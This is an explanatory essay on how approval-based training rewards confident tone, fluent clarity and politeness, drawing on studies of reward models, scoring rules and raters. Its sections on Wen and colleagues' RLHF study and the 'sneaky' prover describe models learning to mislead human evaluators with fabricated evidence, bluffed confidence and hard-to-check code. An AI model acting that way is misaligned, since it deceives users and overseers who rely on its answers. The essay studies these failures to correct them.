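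In a counterfactual test, a juror reads two versions of a witness's statement that differ only in whether the witness is "absolutely sure" or "fairly sure", and she is more inclined to convict after the first. She has responded to a reason if the witness said this at a properly run first lineup, but largely to framing if he said it at the trial, after months of encouragement. The wording could be identical in both cases, so the tester has to find out how the witness became confident.

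It would be a mistake to make a general rule of either trusting confidence or ignoring it. Treating Thompson's confidence as a reason to believe her helped convict Cotton. But jurors who ignored confidence altogether would also have to ignore her hesitation over the photographs, which was a good warning that she might be wrong.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Training on approval can affect a chatbot's confidence much as encouragement from the police affects a witness's. If raters approve of confident answers, right or wrong, the chatbot learns to sound confident even when it is wrong.

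Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found early evidence that raters do this. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive each answer was.

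Changing the tone might also change how many errors the models made, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

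The instruction to answer cautiously also raised the model's refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison. Otherwise, some of the apparent dislike of caution would have been dislike of getting no answer.

An approver who checks an answer's facts should need to rely less on its tone, because tone adds no evidence of accuracy once the facts are known. In this experiment, however, the tone seems to have influenced the check itself. Asking raters to look for errors before giving their verdict may therefore be only a partial remedy.

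Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, where 1 is a perfect match. This figure is harder to interpret because assertive answers may really have been better, or raters may have found good answers more assertive.

### Reward models and stated confidence

A tester can add a confidence score to an answer without changing the answer, which creates unusually clean counterfactual pairs. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. They chose the numbers at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

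When two copies of the same answer differed only in their stated confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even if the answer was bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores. Before training on approval, chatbots gave a wide range of confidence scores on a set of common-sense questions. Afterward, most of their scores were near the top of the scale.

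Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward models on four versions of each pair: the better and the worse answer, each with high and with low confidence. The penalty during this training is

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{better, high}} - r_{\text{better, low}}) - \log\sigma(r_{\text{worse, low}} - r_{\text{worse, high}}).$$

The reward model's training loss falls when it rewards confidence on the better answer and caution on the worse one. A chatbot trained with such a reward model was better calibrated on school math problems than one trained in the ordinary way. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 percentage points smaller on average, and it got 2.73 percentage points more of the problems right.

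The method needs only existing preference data, not an answer key. This is convenient but also a weakness, because it ties confidence to raters' approval, which is only as good as their judgment of what is true. If raters chose an answer because it was padded, the reward model learns that the padded answer deserves high confidence.

### A required order

For questions with known answers, Fein and colleagues set a clearer standard. They compared plain statements ("The answer is...") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). Write $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one, and $+U$ for an added expression of uncertainty. A reward model that is capable of judging the question should give scores in this order:

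$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

A hedge should therefore lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. A reward model whose scores were unaffected by hedges would still satisfy the formula, because its inequalities allow ties, but Fein and colleagues want a wrong answer to score higher when it is hedged.

The order makes sense even when the approver has the answer key and can judge whether the answer is right without relying on its tone. The user doesn't have the key, so a hedge on a wrong answer gives him reason to check it before he acts.

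The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did not follow this order. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the oldest model to 30.6 for the smallest of the newer ones. On math problems, all five scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than a hedged right one more than half the time. The table shows the results on these problems before and after a repair that removes the direction representing hedging from a model's internal numbers, like the repair for wordiness.

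| Reward model | Preferred hedged right to plain wrong | After repair | Preferred hedged wrong to plain wrong | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.0% | 50.8% | 26.7% | 46.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% | 58.6% | 1.8% | 52.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% | 78.1% | 3.3% | 65.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 68.2% | 5.6% | 57.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 68.1% | 0.7% | 60.2% |

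The preference for plain statements was not universal. On one set of general-knowledge questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's scoring of hedged answers depended on whether it could identify the correct answer. On a broad set of academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not. After the repair, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the model now usually preferred the hedged version on questions it got wrong.

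A related experiment shows the danger of removing too much. Fein and colleagues recorded which confidence label ("low", "medium" or "high") each reward model preferred on a correct answer, and how well this preference predicted whether the model had picked that answer over the wrong ones. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the directions that represent these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing them at 1.5 times that strength reduced it to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even the standard removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. That model's label preference already contained useful information, and the correction removed much of it.

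### The lucky guess

The required order can reward unjustified confidence. Suppose a user asks in which of four years a treaty was signed. The chatbot guesses at random, states 1648 as a fact, and happens to be right. The order gives this answer the top score, above an honest "I'm not sure, but I think 1648", even though the chatbot should have hedged. MacCoun and colleagues' participants would probably agree that it should have, since they cared about whether a speaker was justified as well as whether she was right.

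The objection seems correct about this one answer, but the reward model can't act on it because a lucky guess and real knowledge produce the same text. The reward model can still make guessing a bad policy over many questions.

Let $a$ be the points that a right answer gains from being stated plainly, and $b$ the points that a wrong answer loses. A chatbot that has a probability $p$ of being right does better to speak plainly only if

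$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the chatbot should hedge whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. A guess among four years is right 25% of the time, so bluffing loses points on average. But if $a$ is four times $b$, the threshold falls to 20%, and the same bluff gains points on average. Both reward models follow the required order, but that order fixes only whether a hedge raises or lowers the score. Whether the chatbot does better by being honest also depends on the size of the change. Most of the reward models in the table are worse than either, because on math problems they usually give a wrong answer more points when it is stated plainly, so bluffing gains points however unlikely the answer is to be right.

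### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Statisticians have a solution to the problem of how far the score should move. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which a forecaster expects the best result by stating what she really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score. If $q$ is the stated probability that an answer is right, and $o$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the loss is

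$$(q - o)^2.$$

A system that is right 70% of the time and says 70% expects a loss of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If it says 90%, it expects $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$. It gains a little whenever it is right but loses more when it is wrong. In general, if the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first part is zero only when the stated probability equals the true one. The second part depends on how uncertain each answer is, so the chatbot that says 90% or 50% also scores better than the one that always says 70%. Their expected losses are 0.17 and 0.21, although both are perfectly calibrated.

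Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Leng and colleagues' second method subtracts a running average of scores from an answer's score, multiplies the difference by the stated confidence minus 0.5, and adds twice the result to the chatbot's reward. Confidence above 50% therefore raises the reward for an answer that scores above the average and lowers it for one that scores below. Confidence under 50% does the opposite. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of scoring one point above the average and a 30% chance of scoring one point below. Stating 70% confidence then adds an expected 0.16 to the reward, while stating 100% adds 0.40. The method did reduce overconfidence in their experiments, but a chatbot that fully exploited it would always state either 0% or 100% confidence.

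Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train language models with the Brier score. The usual reward for questions with a known answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by bluffing. Their method, RLCR, has the model state its confidence and subtracts the Brier loss from the usual reward:

$$\text{reward} = o - (q - o)^2.$$

A right answer with 100% confidence gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, and a wrong answer with 100% confidence gets −1. If a model honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$. The reward therefore encourages the model to find the best answer as well as to report its doubts.

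*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of scoring rule matters. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its loss has no upper limit. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With a logarithmic loss, reporting that confidence honestly would earn an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. With the Brier loss, the honest report would earn 0.25 on average, more than the deliberately wrong answer.

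Damani and colleagues report that ordinary training on right and wrong answers made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions not used in training. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same form of reward and also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

Calibration may not carry over fully to new subjects, however. One method compared in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a small model on the Brier score alone. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average on trivia questions like those in its training, and by about 33 points on school math problems. Its confidence was also less informative on math, where a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 83% on trivia. Chance would give 50%.

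These methods train models to state numbers, but most chatbot answers express confidence in words. A developer can extend the method by deciding what each phrase stands for. Suppose a plain statement counts as 90% and "I think" as 50%. The RLCR formula then gives these rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, stated plainly | 0.99 |
| Right, hedged | 0.75 |
| Wrong, hedged | −0.25 |
| Wrong, stated plainly | −0.81 |

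This keeps the order that Fein and colleagues require and specifies the distances between the steps. Answering without a hedge is better than hedging only when the answer is more than 70% likely to be right, so a chatbot guessing among four possible years would do better to hedge.

The developer can leave open whether a confident tone is good or bad in general, but she has to decide what phrases such as "I think" mean. Her users may understand them differently, and some will take "I think" for politeness instead of doubt. To score the chatbot's confidence, she also needs to know which answers are right. She can know this for questions about treaties or arithmetic, but not for whether someone should leave a secure job to start a bakery. For questions like that, developers still depend on approvers, who may simply like a confident answer.

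## Clarity

People call an answer clear for several reasons. It may be easy to read, easy to check, or precise about what it claims, or it may leave the reader feeling that she has understood. An approver can reward any of these qualities, but not all of them help her tell a good answer from a bad one.

### One proof written three ways

The product of any three consecutive whole numbers, such as 4 × 5 × 6 = 120, is divisible by 6. Here are three attempts to prove it.

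| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Smooth | Whole numbers follow a steady rhythm, and 2 and 3, the ingredients of 6, keep returning in it. Three neighbors in a row always catch the whole pattern between them, so their product has everything that 6 needs. |
| Stepwise | Of any two consecutive numbers, one is even, so 2 divides the product. Of any three, one is a multiple of 3, so 3 divides it too. A number that both 2 and 3 divide is a multiple of 6. |
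| Compact | $n(n+1)(n+2) = 6\binom{n+2}{3}$ |

The smooth version is easy to read and may make a reader feel she sees why the claim is true, but it contains nothing precise enough to check. Replacing 2, 3 and 6 with 3, 4 and 12 makes the claim false (1 × 2 × 3 is only 6), yet the smooth version reads just as well. With the same change, the stepwise version would have to include the statement that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 4, and a reader can see that 1, 2 and 3 are a counterexample.

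The compact version is precise. The symbol $\binom{n+2}{3}$ stands for the number of ways to choose three things from $n+2$, which must be a whole number. A mathematician can read and check this in seconds, but a student who has never seen the symbol can't do either. Even the mathematician may feel that the formula doesn't show why the claim is true.

A precise answer isn't always easy to check. "The trillionth decimal digit of pi is 7" is precise and easy to read, but few readers could test it. Precision can also make an answer harder to read. *In defence of obfuscation* (2023) argues that a precise account of a subject sometimes has to reproduce its obscurity and uncertainty.

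### Right answers up, wrong answers down

Clarity that makes an answer easier to check helps readers judge whether it is right, so it should raise approval of right answers and lower approval of wrong ones.

Let $c$ be the probability that the approver finds out whether an answer is right, and let $g$ be the probability that she approves it when she hasn't found out. If her checks never mislead her, then

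$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{right}) = c + (1-c)g, \qquad P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong}) = (1-c)g.$$

Making an answer easier to check raises $c$, which raises the first probability and lowers the second. A style that is merely pleasant to read raises $g$, which raises both probabilities by the same amount. The last column of the table shows the share of her verdicts that are correct when half of the answers are right.

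| Version of the answers | $c$ | $g$ | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 50% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Easier to check | 80% | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Only pleasanter to read | 40% | 75% | 85% | 45% | 70% |
| Both | 80% | 75% | 95% | 15% | 90% |

A tester can take some right and wrong answers, write a clearer version of each, and ask approvers whether each version is correct. If clarity raises approval of right and wrong answers by the same amount, approvers are approving more answers without getting better at telling right from wrong. Clearer writing can't make a wrong answer right, so the extra approval is not a response to correctness.

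The share of correct verdicts makes this easier to see. On an equal mix of right and wrong answers it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[c + (1-c)g\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (1-c)g\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c).$$

The generosity $g$ cancels out, so this figure measures only how well the approver can check.

The test can miss framing when both effects occur together. In the last row of the table, approval of wrong answers falls from 30% to 15%, which looks like a success, but it would have fallen to 10% without the pleasant style. A uniform rise in judgments of correctness is also much harder to defend than a uniform rise in overall ratings. The rise in overall ratings may be partly deserved, because someone choosing between two equally correct answers has good reason to prefer the one that takes less effort.

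### Clarity as a signal to stop

So far, $c$ has depended only on the answer. It also depends on how long the approver keeps checking, and a feeling of clarity may lead her to stop. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, makes an argument of this kind about beliefs in general:

1. People can't investigate every question to the end, so they need a signal that they have thought enough.
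2. The sense of clarity is one such signal. Confusion prompts people to keep thinking, and clarity lets them stop.
3. A person can feel that something is clear without understanding it.
4. Other people can produce this feeling deliberately, and they find it easier if they don't have to be accurate.
5. So anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get people to stop before they find the flaws.

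The third premise follows from the purpose of the signal, which is to save a person the full investigation she would need to be certain that she understood something. For the fourth, Nguyen points out that real understanding makes it easy to see connections, classify new cases and explain things to others. A conspiracy theory can offer the same experience by attributing every event, including disagreement with the theory, to a single plot. A manipulator only needs to imitate understanding well enough that people stop investigating.

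The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Nguyen calls this premise a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical study, and supports it mainly by pointing to how much it would explain.

If he is right, a smooth style can make approval a worse guide to correctness. Suppose it raises $g$ from 50% to 75% but also leads the approver to check less, so $c$ falls from 40% to 20%. She now approves 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. She approves more answers than before, but her share of correct verdicts has fallen from 70% to 60%.

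This can happen without a manipulator. Nguyen's other main example is institutional numbers such as grade averages, which administrators introduce for good reasons but students may then treat as the measure of their education. Training on approval could have a similar effect if a smooth style makes raters stop checking.

The best reply to Nguyen is that it is usually sensible to stop inquiring when something feels clear. Writers who understand a subject tend to explain it better, so a reader who distrusts clear explanations will waste time on sound ones and may reject some. An approver who marked down every answer that reads smoothly would mark down the stepwise proof along with the smooth one, and lowering approval uniformly is no better than raising it uniformly.

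Nguyen accepts part of this. He considers the habit a reasonable way for people with limited time to cope, and when an idea seems too satisfying, he advises investigating it further rather than rejecting it. Investigating further raises $c$ without changing $g$, but it takes time. How often clear explanations are sound remains in dispute, and this will vary by setting. Nguyen's worry is most serious where mistakes have no obvious consequences. A bad moral theory, for example, may never be exposed the way a bad theory of bridge building eventually is when a bridge collapses.

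### When ease is evidence of truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains why it makes claims more believable. People judge a claim by asking whether it fits what they know, whether it is consistent, what evidence supports it, whether others accept it and whether its source is credible. They can answer each question by looking at the details or by noticing how easy the claim is to process, and ease favors acceptance on all five.

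People notice that something feels easy without noticing why. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, people expected an exercise routine to be harder when its instructions were in a hard-to-read font.

Repetition is the best-studied way to make a statement easier to process. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found in 1977 that people rate a statement as more likely to be true when they hear it a second time (recounted in Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues, 2011). One such statement was that in Malaya, a man jailed for drunkenness is joined in jail by his wife. Many later experiments have found the same effect.

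Print has a similar effect. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz in which participants saw true and false statements either in black on white or in yellow on white, which is harder to read. They judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that. By the test above, this is framing, because the color of the print helped false statements as well as true ones.

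Still, using ease as a sign of truth can be sound even if it fails in a laboratory. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, ask whether people are justified in doing this. They use Bayes' theorem and the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to Nguyen's summary, they conclude that ease is a good guide when most of the statements around a person are true, and that it gets better as the proportion of true statements rises.

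The calculation is the same as for long answers. Suppose half of the statements a person judges are true, and she finds a statement easy to read only if she has seen it before. If she has seen 40% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, an easy statement is true 80% of the time. If the people around her mostly lie, and she has seen 10% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones, an easy statement is true only 20% of the time, and she would be right more often if she disbelieved the easy ones.

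Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposes that people learn from experience how well ease of processing predicts truth, which Brunswik called its validity, and use it accordingly. In one of his experiments, participants first saw statements in which high contrast, which makes reading easier, went with falsehood and low contrast with truth. They then applied what they had learned to statements that were easy to process for a different reason.

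*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports this account. Repetition can make a claim seem more fake, which should not happen if ease simply made people feel well disposed towards the claim.

Ease also has less influence when people have a better basis for judgment. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants relied on whether a statement came from an expert or a layperson, and pictures that should have made the statements easier to process had no effect.

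Reber and Unkelbach's condition gives little reason to trust a chatbot's fluent style. Their argument works because familiarity comes from what a person has met before, which a writer can't easily change. A chatbot can write true and false answers equally smoothly, and when it does, the smoothness is no evidence that an answer is true.

The way developers collect approval may worsen this problem. Schwarz reports that ease influences people more when it changes from one item to the next, so a rater who compares two answers side by side is probably more susceptible than one who rates a single answer.

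### Training for answers that are easy to check

If ease of reading is unreliable, developers could reward ease of checking directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call an answer legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check.

Researchers trained a language model to solve school math problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

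Their alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns to convince the verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns points for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns points for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.

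In the next round, the verifier also learns from the sneaky solutions that fooled it. The game aims for two properties, which match the two halves of the test for clarity. Completeness means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one from a prover trying to fool it.

The sneaky prover's early solutions contained obvious nonsense, but its later ones were mostly sound, with a single slip. In one, it calculated how many gallons of paint were needed for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it answered four gallons instead of three.

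The main human experiment used 75 judges, who gave about 16,000 verdicts. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as its training went on. Each judge saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so they couldn't have become more accurate just by approving more solutions. By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct.

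The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that developers might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to turn the working into a readable justification.

The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. In a pilot study, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over successive rounds. But the pilot had only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed. In the same pilot, training that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, regardless of correctness, produced no significant change in human accuracy.

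The game worked with a verifier built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but it produced hard-to-read solutions when the verifier was ten times smaller than that or as large as the prover. Better settings might have helped. The method needs known answers, which limits it to subjects like school math.

### More approval, but not more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models on two tasks with known answers, before and after ordinary training on approval or a close substitute for it.

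In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model built from human judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests for each problem. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

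The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten and could run the programs on their own tests. Evaluators in both groups earned more when their verdicts were right.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
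| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases.

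These figures also indicate which answers received the extra approval, because approving another wrong answer adds a wrong verdict, while approving another right answer removes one. Assuming the share of correct answers stayed constant, evaluators approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong answers per hundred in the three cases. They approved about 5 fewer right answers in the first case, 1 more in the second and the same number in the third. If evaluators had only become more generous, they would have approved more right answers too. Almost all of the gain went to wrong answers, so they had also become worse at checking.

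On the reading task, the training made bad arguments more coherent. The original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments supported the wrong answer consistently and included more convincing fabricated evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

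The programs, by contrast, became harder to read. Incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up trying to follow them and relied on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, yet it passed every test that the evaluator wrote. The original program was also wrong, but its faulty part was in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find it.

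The result fits Nguyen's conclusion better than his explanation, because the evaluators didn't stop early. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They investigated for at least as long but found less. Raters who aren't paid to be right might well stop sooner.

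The programming result is also less surprising than the reading result, because the reward came directly from passing simple tests, and the evaluators used simple tests too. Both tasks had tight time limits, so evaluators with an hour for each answer might have caught many more mistakes. Still, the problem seems to come from the reward rather than from this kind of training in general. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models' answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

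A fixed bonus for readable answers would probably have helped with the programs, because evaluators could find the mistakes in readable programs. On the reading task, it could have rewarded the coherence that made wrong answers convincing.

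## Politeness

Some people who ask chatbots for advice are grieving or frightened, or badly want good news. For them, the manner of an answer can matter as much as its content. A polite answer shows consideration for the reader's feelings and dignity. Four other features often accompany politeness and are easy to confuse with it. Suppose someone sends a chatbot his plan to open a café.

| Feature | What it is | Example |
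|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Consideration for the reader's feelings and dignity | "Thank you for sending this. I'm afraid I see a problem." |
| Warmth | Friendliness that suggests goodwill | "I'd love to see you succeed." |
| Flattery | Praise that the reader hasn't earned | "This is the best plan I've ever read." |
| Agreement | Endorsing what the reader believes | "Yes, the location is perfect." |
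| Hedging | Making a claim weaker or less certain | "Sales may possibly fall a little short." |

Politeness is different from warmth, since a bank can refuse a loan politely but coldly, and an old friend can be warm but rude. Agreeing that a location is perfect isn't flattery if it really is perfect. Hedging is honest when the writer is unsure, but people also hedge out of politeness when they are sure.

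### Protecting face

The best-known theory of politeness comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who built on the sociologist Erving Goffman. They argue that everyone has "face", a public self-esteem that they want other people to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free from other people's demands. Criticism threatens positive face and an order threatens negative face, so people soften both. For example, someone who asks "Could you possibly move your car?" at least pretends that the driver may refuse.

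Politeness is often part of what makes an answer good. Suppose a widow asks how to close her late husband's bank account. A curt list of steps is a worse answer than the same steps given kindly. Kindness, unlike a confident tone, still matters after she has confirmed that every step is right. Length and clarity can also be part of what makes an answer good, but politeness is whenever the reader is in distress.

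Politeness may matter here only because it comforts the widow. This makes little difference to a tester, because it is hard to write her an answer that is both comforting and rude.

### One verdict, three replies

The man with the café plan has $36,000 in savings. The rent is $6,000 a month and he would make $2 on each coffee, so he has to sell about 100 coffees a day to pay the rent. He expects to sell 40. At that rate he would lose $3,600 a month and run out of savings in ten months. He asks whether he should go ahead.

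| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Blunt | Don't open this café. You need to sell 100 coffees a day to pay the rent, and you expect to sell 40. The plan is hopeless. |
| Polite | Thank you for showing me this. You have clearly worked hard on it, so I'm sorry to say that I don't think you should open the café. You need to sell 100 coffees a day to pay the rent, and you expect to sell 40. |
| Veiled | Thank you for showing me this. You have clearly worked hard on it, and a café is a lovely idea! You might possibly want to look at the sales figures again at some point, as rents can be a little demanding. |

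Suppose he gives the blunt reply 2 points out of 5, the polite one 4 and the veiled one 5. The polite reply contains the same verdict and figures as the blunt one, so its two extra points are for its manner, and they are justified. Its manner may also help him read the whole reply, since a man who feels insulted may stop before he gets to the figures. The veiled reply gets its extra point because he doesn't realize that the answer is no.

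A tester can detect the difference by asking him, after each reply, whether the writer thinks he should open the café. If he answers "no" after the polite reply and "yes" after the veiled one, the two replies don't form a counterfactual pair, because they have given him different advice. The tester can then tell him what the writer thinks and let him rate the replies again. His rating of the polite reply should hardly change, because he already knew the verdict. If his rating of the veiled reply drops sharply, he had liked it because it didn't give him the verdict.

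This check only requires deciding what the reader needs to learn from the answer, not how many points politeness is worth. That is easy here because this reader asked for a verdict. It is harder with a patient who asks about her illness but may not want to hear how long she has to live.

### Tactful or unsure

Readers can also misjudge how likely bad news is when it comes with a polite hedge. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same about deafness. The two conditions are about equally common there. Participants indicated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then whether they thought he had said "possibly" because he was unsure or to be tactful.

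| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Best-fitting probability, if they thought he was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Best-fitting probability, if they thought he was tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Best-fitting probability, everyone | 59% | 67% |

Participants took the word to mean a higher probability when the news was worse, and nearly all of the difference came from how many of them heard it as tact. If only 17% had heard it as tact for deafness, the overall probability would have been about 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. But the question about tact came last, so some participants may have decided that the doctor was tactful because they had already chosen a high probability.

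A patient who mistakes an unsure doctor's "possibly" for tact will overestimate her risk, and may turn down a treatment because of an unlikely side effect. If the doctor is sure and says "possibly" only to be kind, a patient who takes the word literally will underestimate her risk.

Working out that somebody is being polite also seems to take effort. Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney (2011), in *Processing Scalar Inferences in Face-Threatening Contexts*, had 356 students imagine that a listener told them "some people loved your speech" or "some people hated your speech", or made a similar comment about a trip they had organized. The students then judged whether it was possible that everybody had loved or hated it. Among students who had no other task, 27% thought so for "loved" and 55% for "hated", presumably because they suspected that the speaker said "some" to be kind. Among students who had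 to remember a pattern of dots at the same time, 44% thought so for both. Distraction seems to have stopped them from allowing for politeness. The evidence is modest, because the experiment used only two scenarios and the fall from 55% to 44% was barely statistically significant.

*The risk of polite misunderstandings* (2011), a review by Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys, concludes that these misunderstandings can be useful when little is at stake but dangerous in a flight emergency or when a patient is choosing a treatment. They are also more common in serious situations, because people take more care to be polite when the news is bad. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings* describes two remedies. Airlines have trained crews to be more assertive, with uncertain results, and Bonnefon suggests teaching professionals to recognize the tone of voice that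 signals politeness.

A written answer has no tone of voice or pauses. Bonnefon's *Some but not all dispreferred turn markers help to interpret scalar terms* found that pauses signal polite understatement better than the word "well" does. Someone who reads "this could possibly be serious" in a chatbot's reply therefore has fewer clues about whether it is a polite understatement than a patient who hears it from a doctor. The chatbot could avoid the problem by expressing sympathy and stating the probability in separate sentences: "I'm sorry, I know this is worrying. About one person in twenty with these symptoms has the disease."

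### Doctors and chatbots

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues reported that raters scored ChatGPT's replies to patients' questions on a public online forum higher than physicians' replies for both quality and empathy. ChatGPT's replies were also much longer, so it was unclear what the raters had liked.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a replication in which a large sample of online participants again rated the chatbot higher for quality and empathy. The researchers also coded the content of the replies. The chatbot's replies offered more validation, praise for seeking help and encouragement to follow up, but they also had more biomedical information and a clearer structure. The physicians' replies seemed more hurried. The chatbot's extra content takes more words, and the comparison can't show how much of the approval was for kindness and how much was for medical content.

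Making the replies equally long is one way to narrow this down. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply, but they studied whether patients could recognize and trust a chatbot's replies, and did not study empathy.

Newer chatbots also do well against forum replies. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors judged answers to health questions from Reddit on ten criteria. At least 90% of their ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro were favorable on nine of the ten, including empathy. GPT-5 fell short of 90% on three criteria, including empathy. For replies by Reddit users labeled as physicians, at least 45% of ratings were unfavorable on nine criteria. But these replies are a low standard, because a doctor answering strangers in her spare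 time may write much less, and less kindly, than she would to her own patients.

Physicians did better than the chatbot in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about medicines, even though the chatbot's answers were more than twice as long (a median of 186 words against 77). But the evaluators recognized the chatbot's answers almost every time, which may have influenced their judgments.

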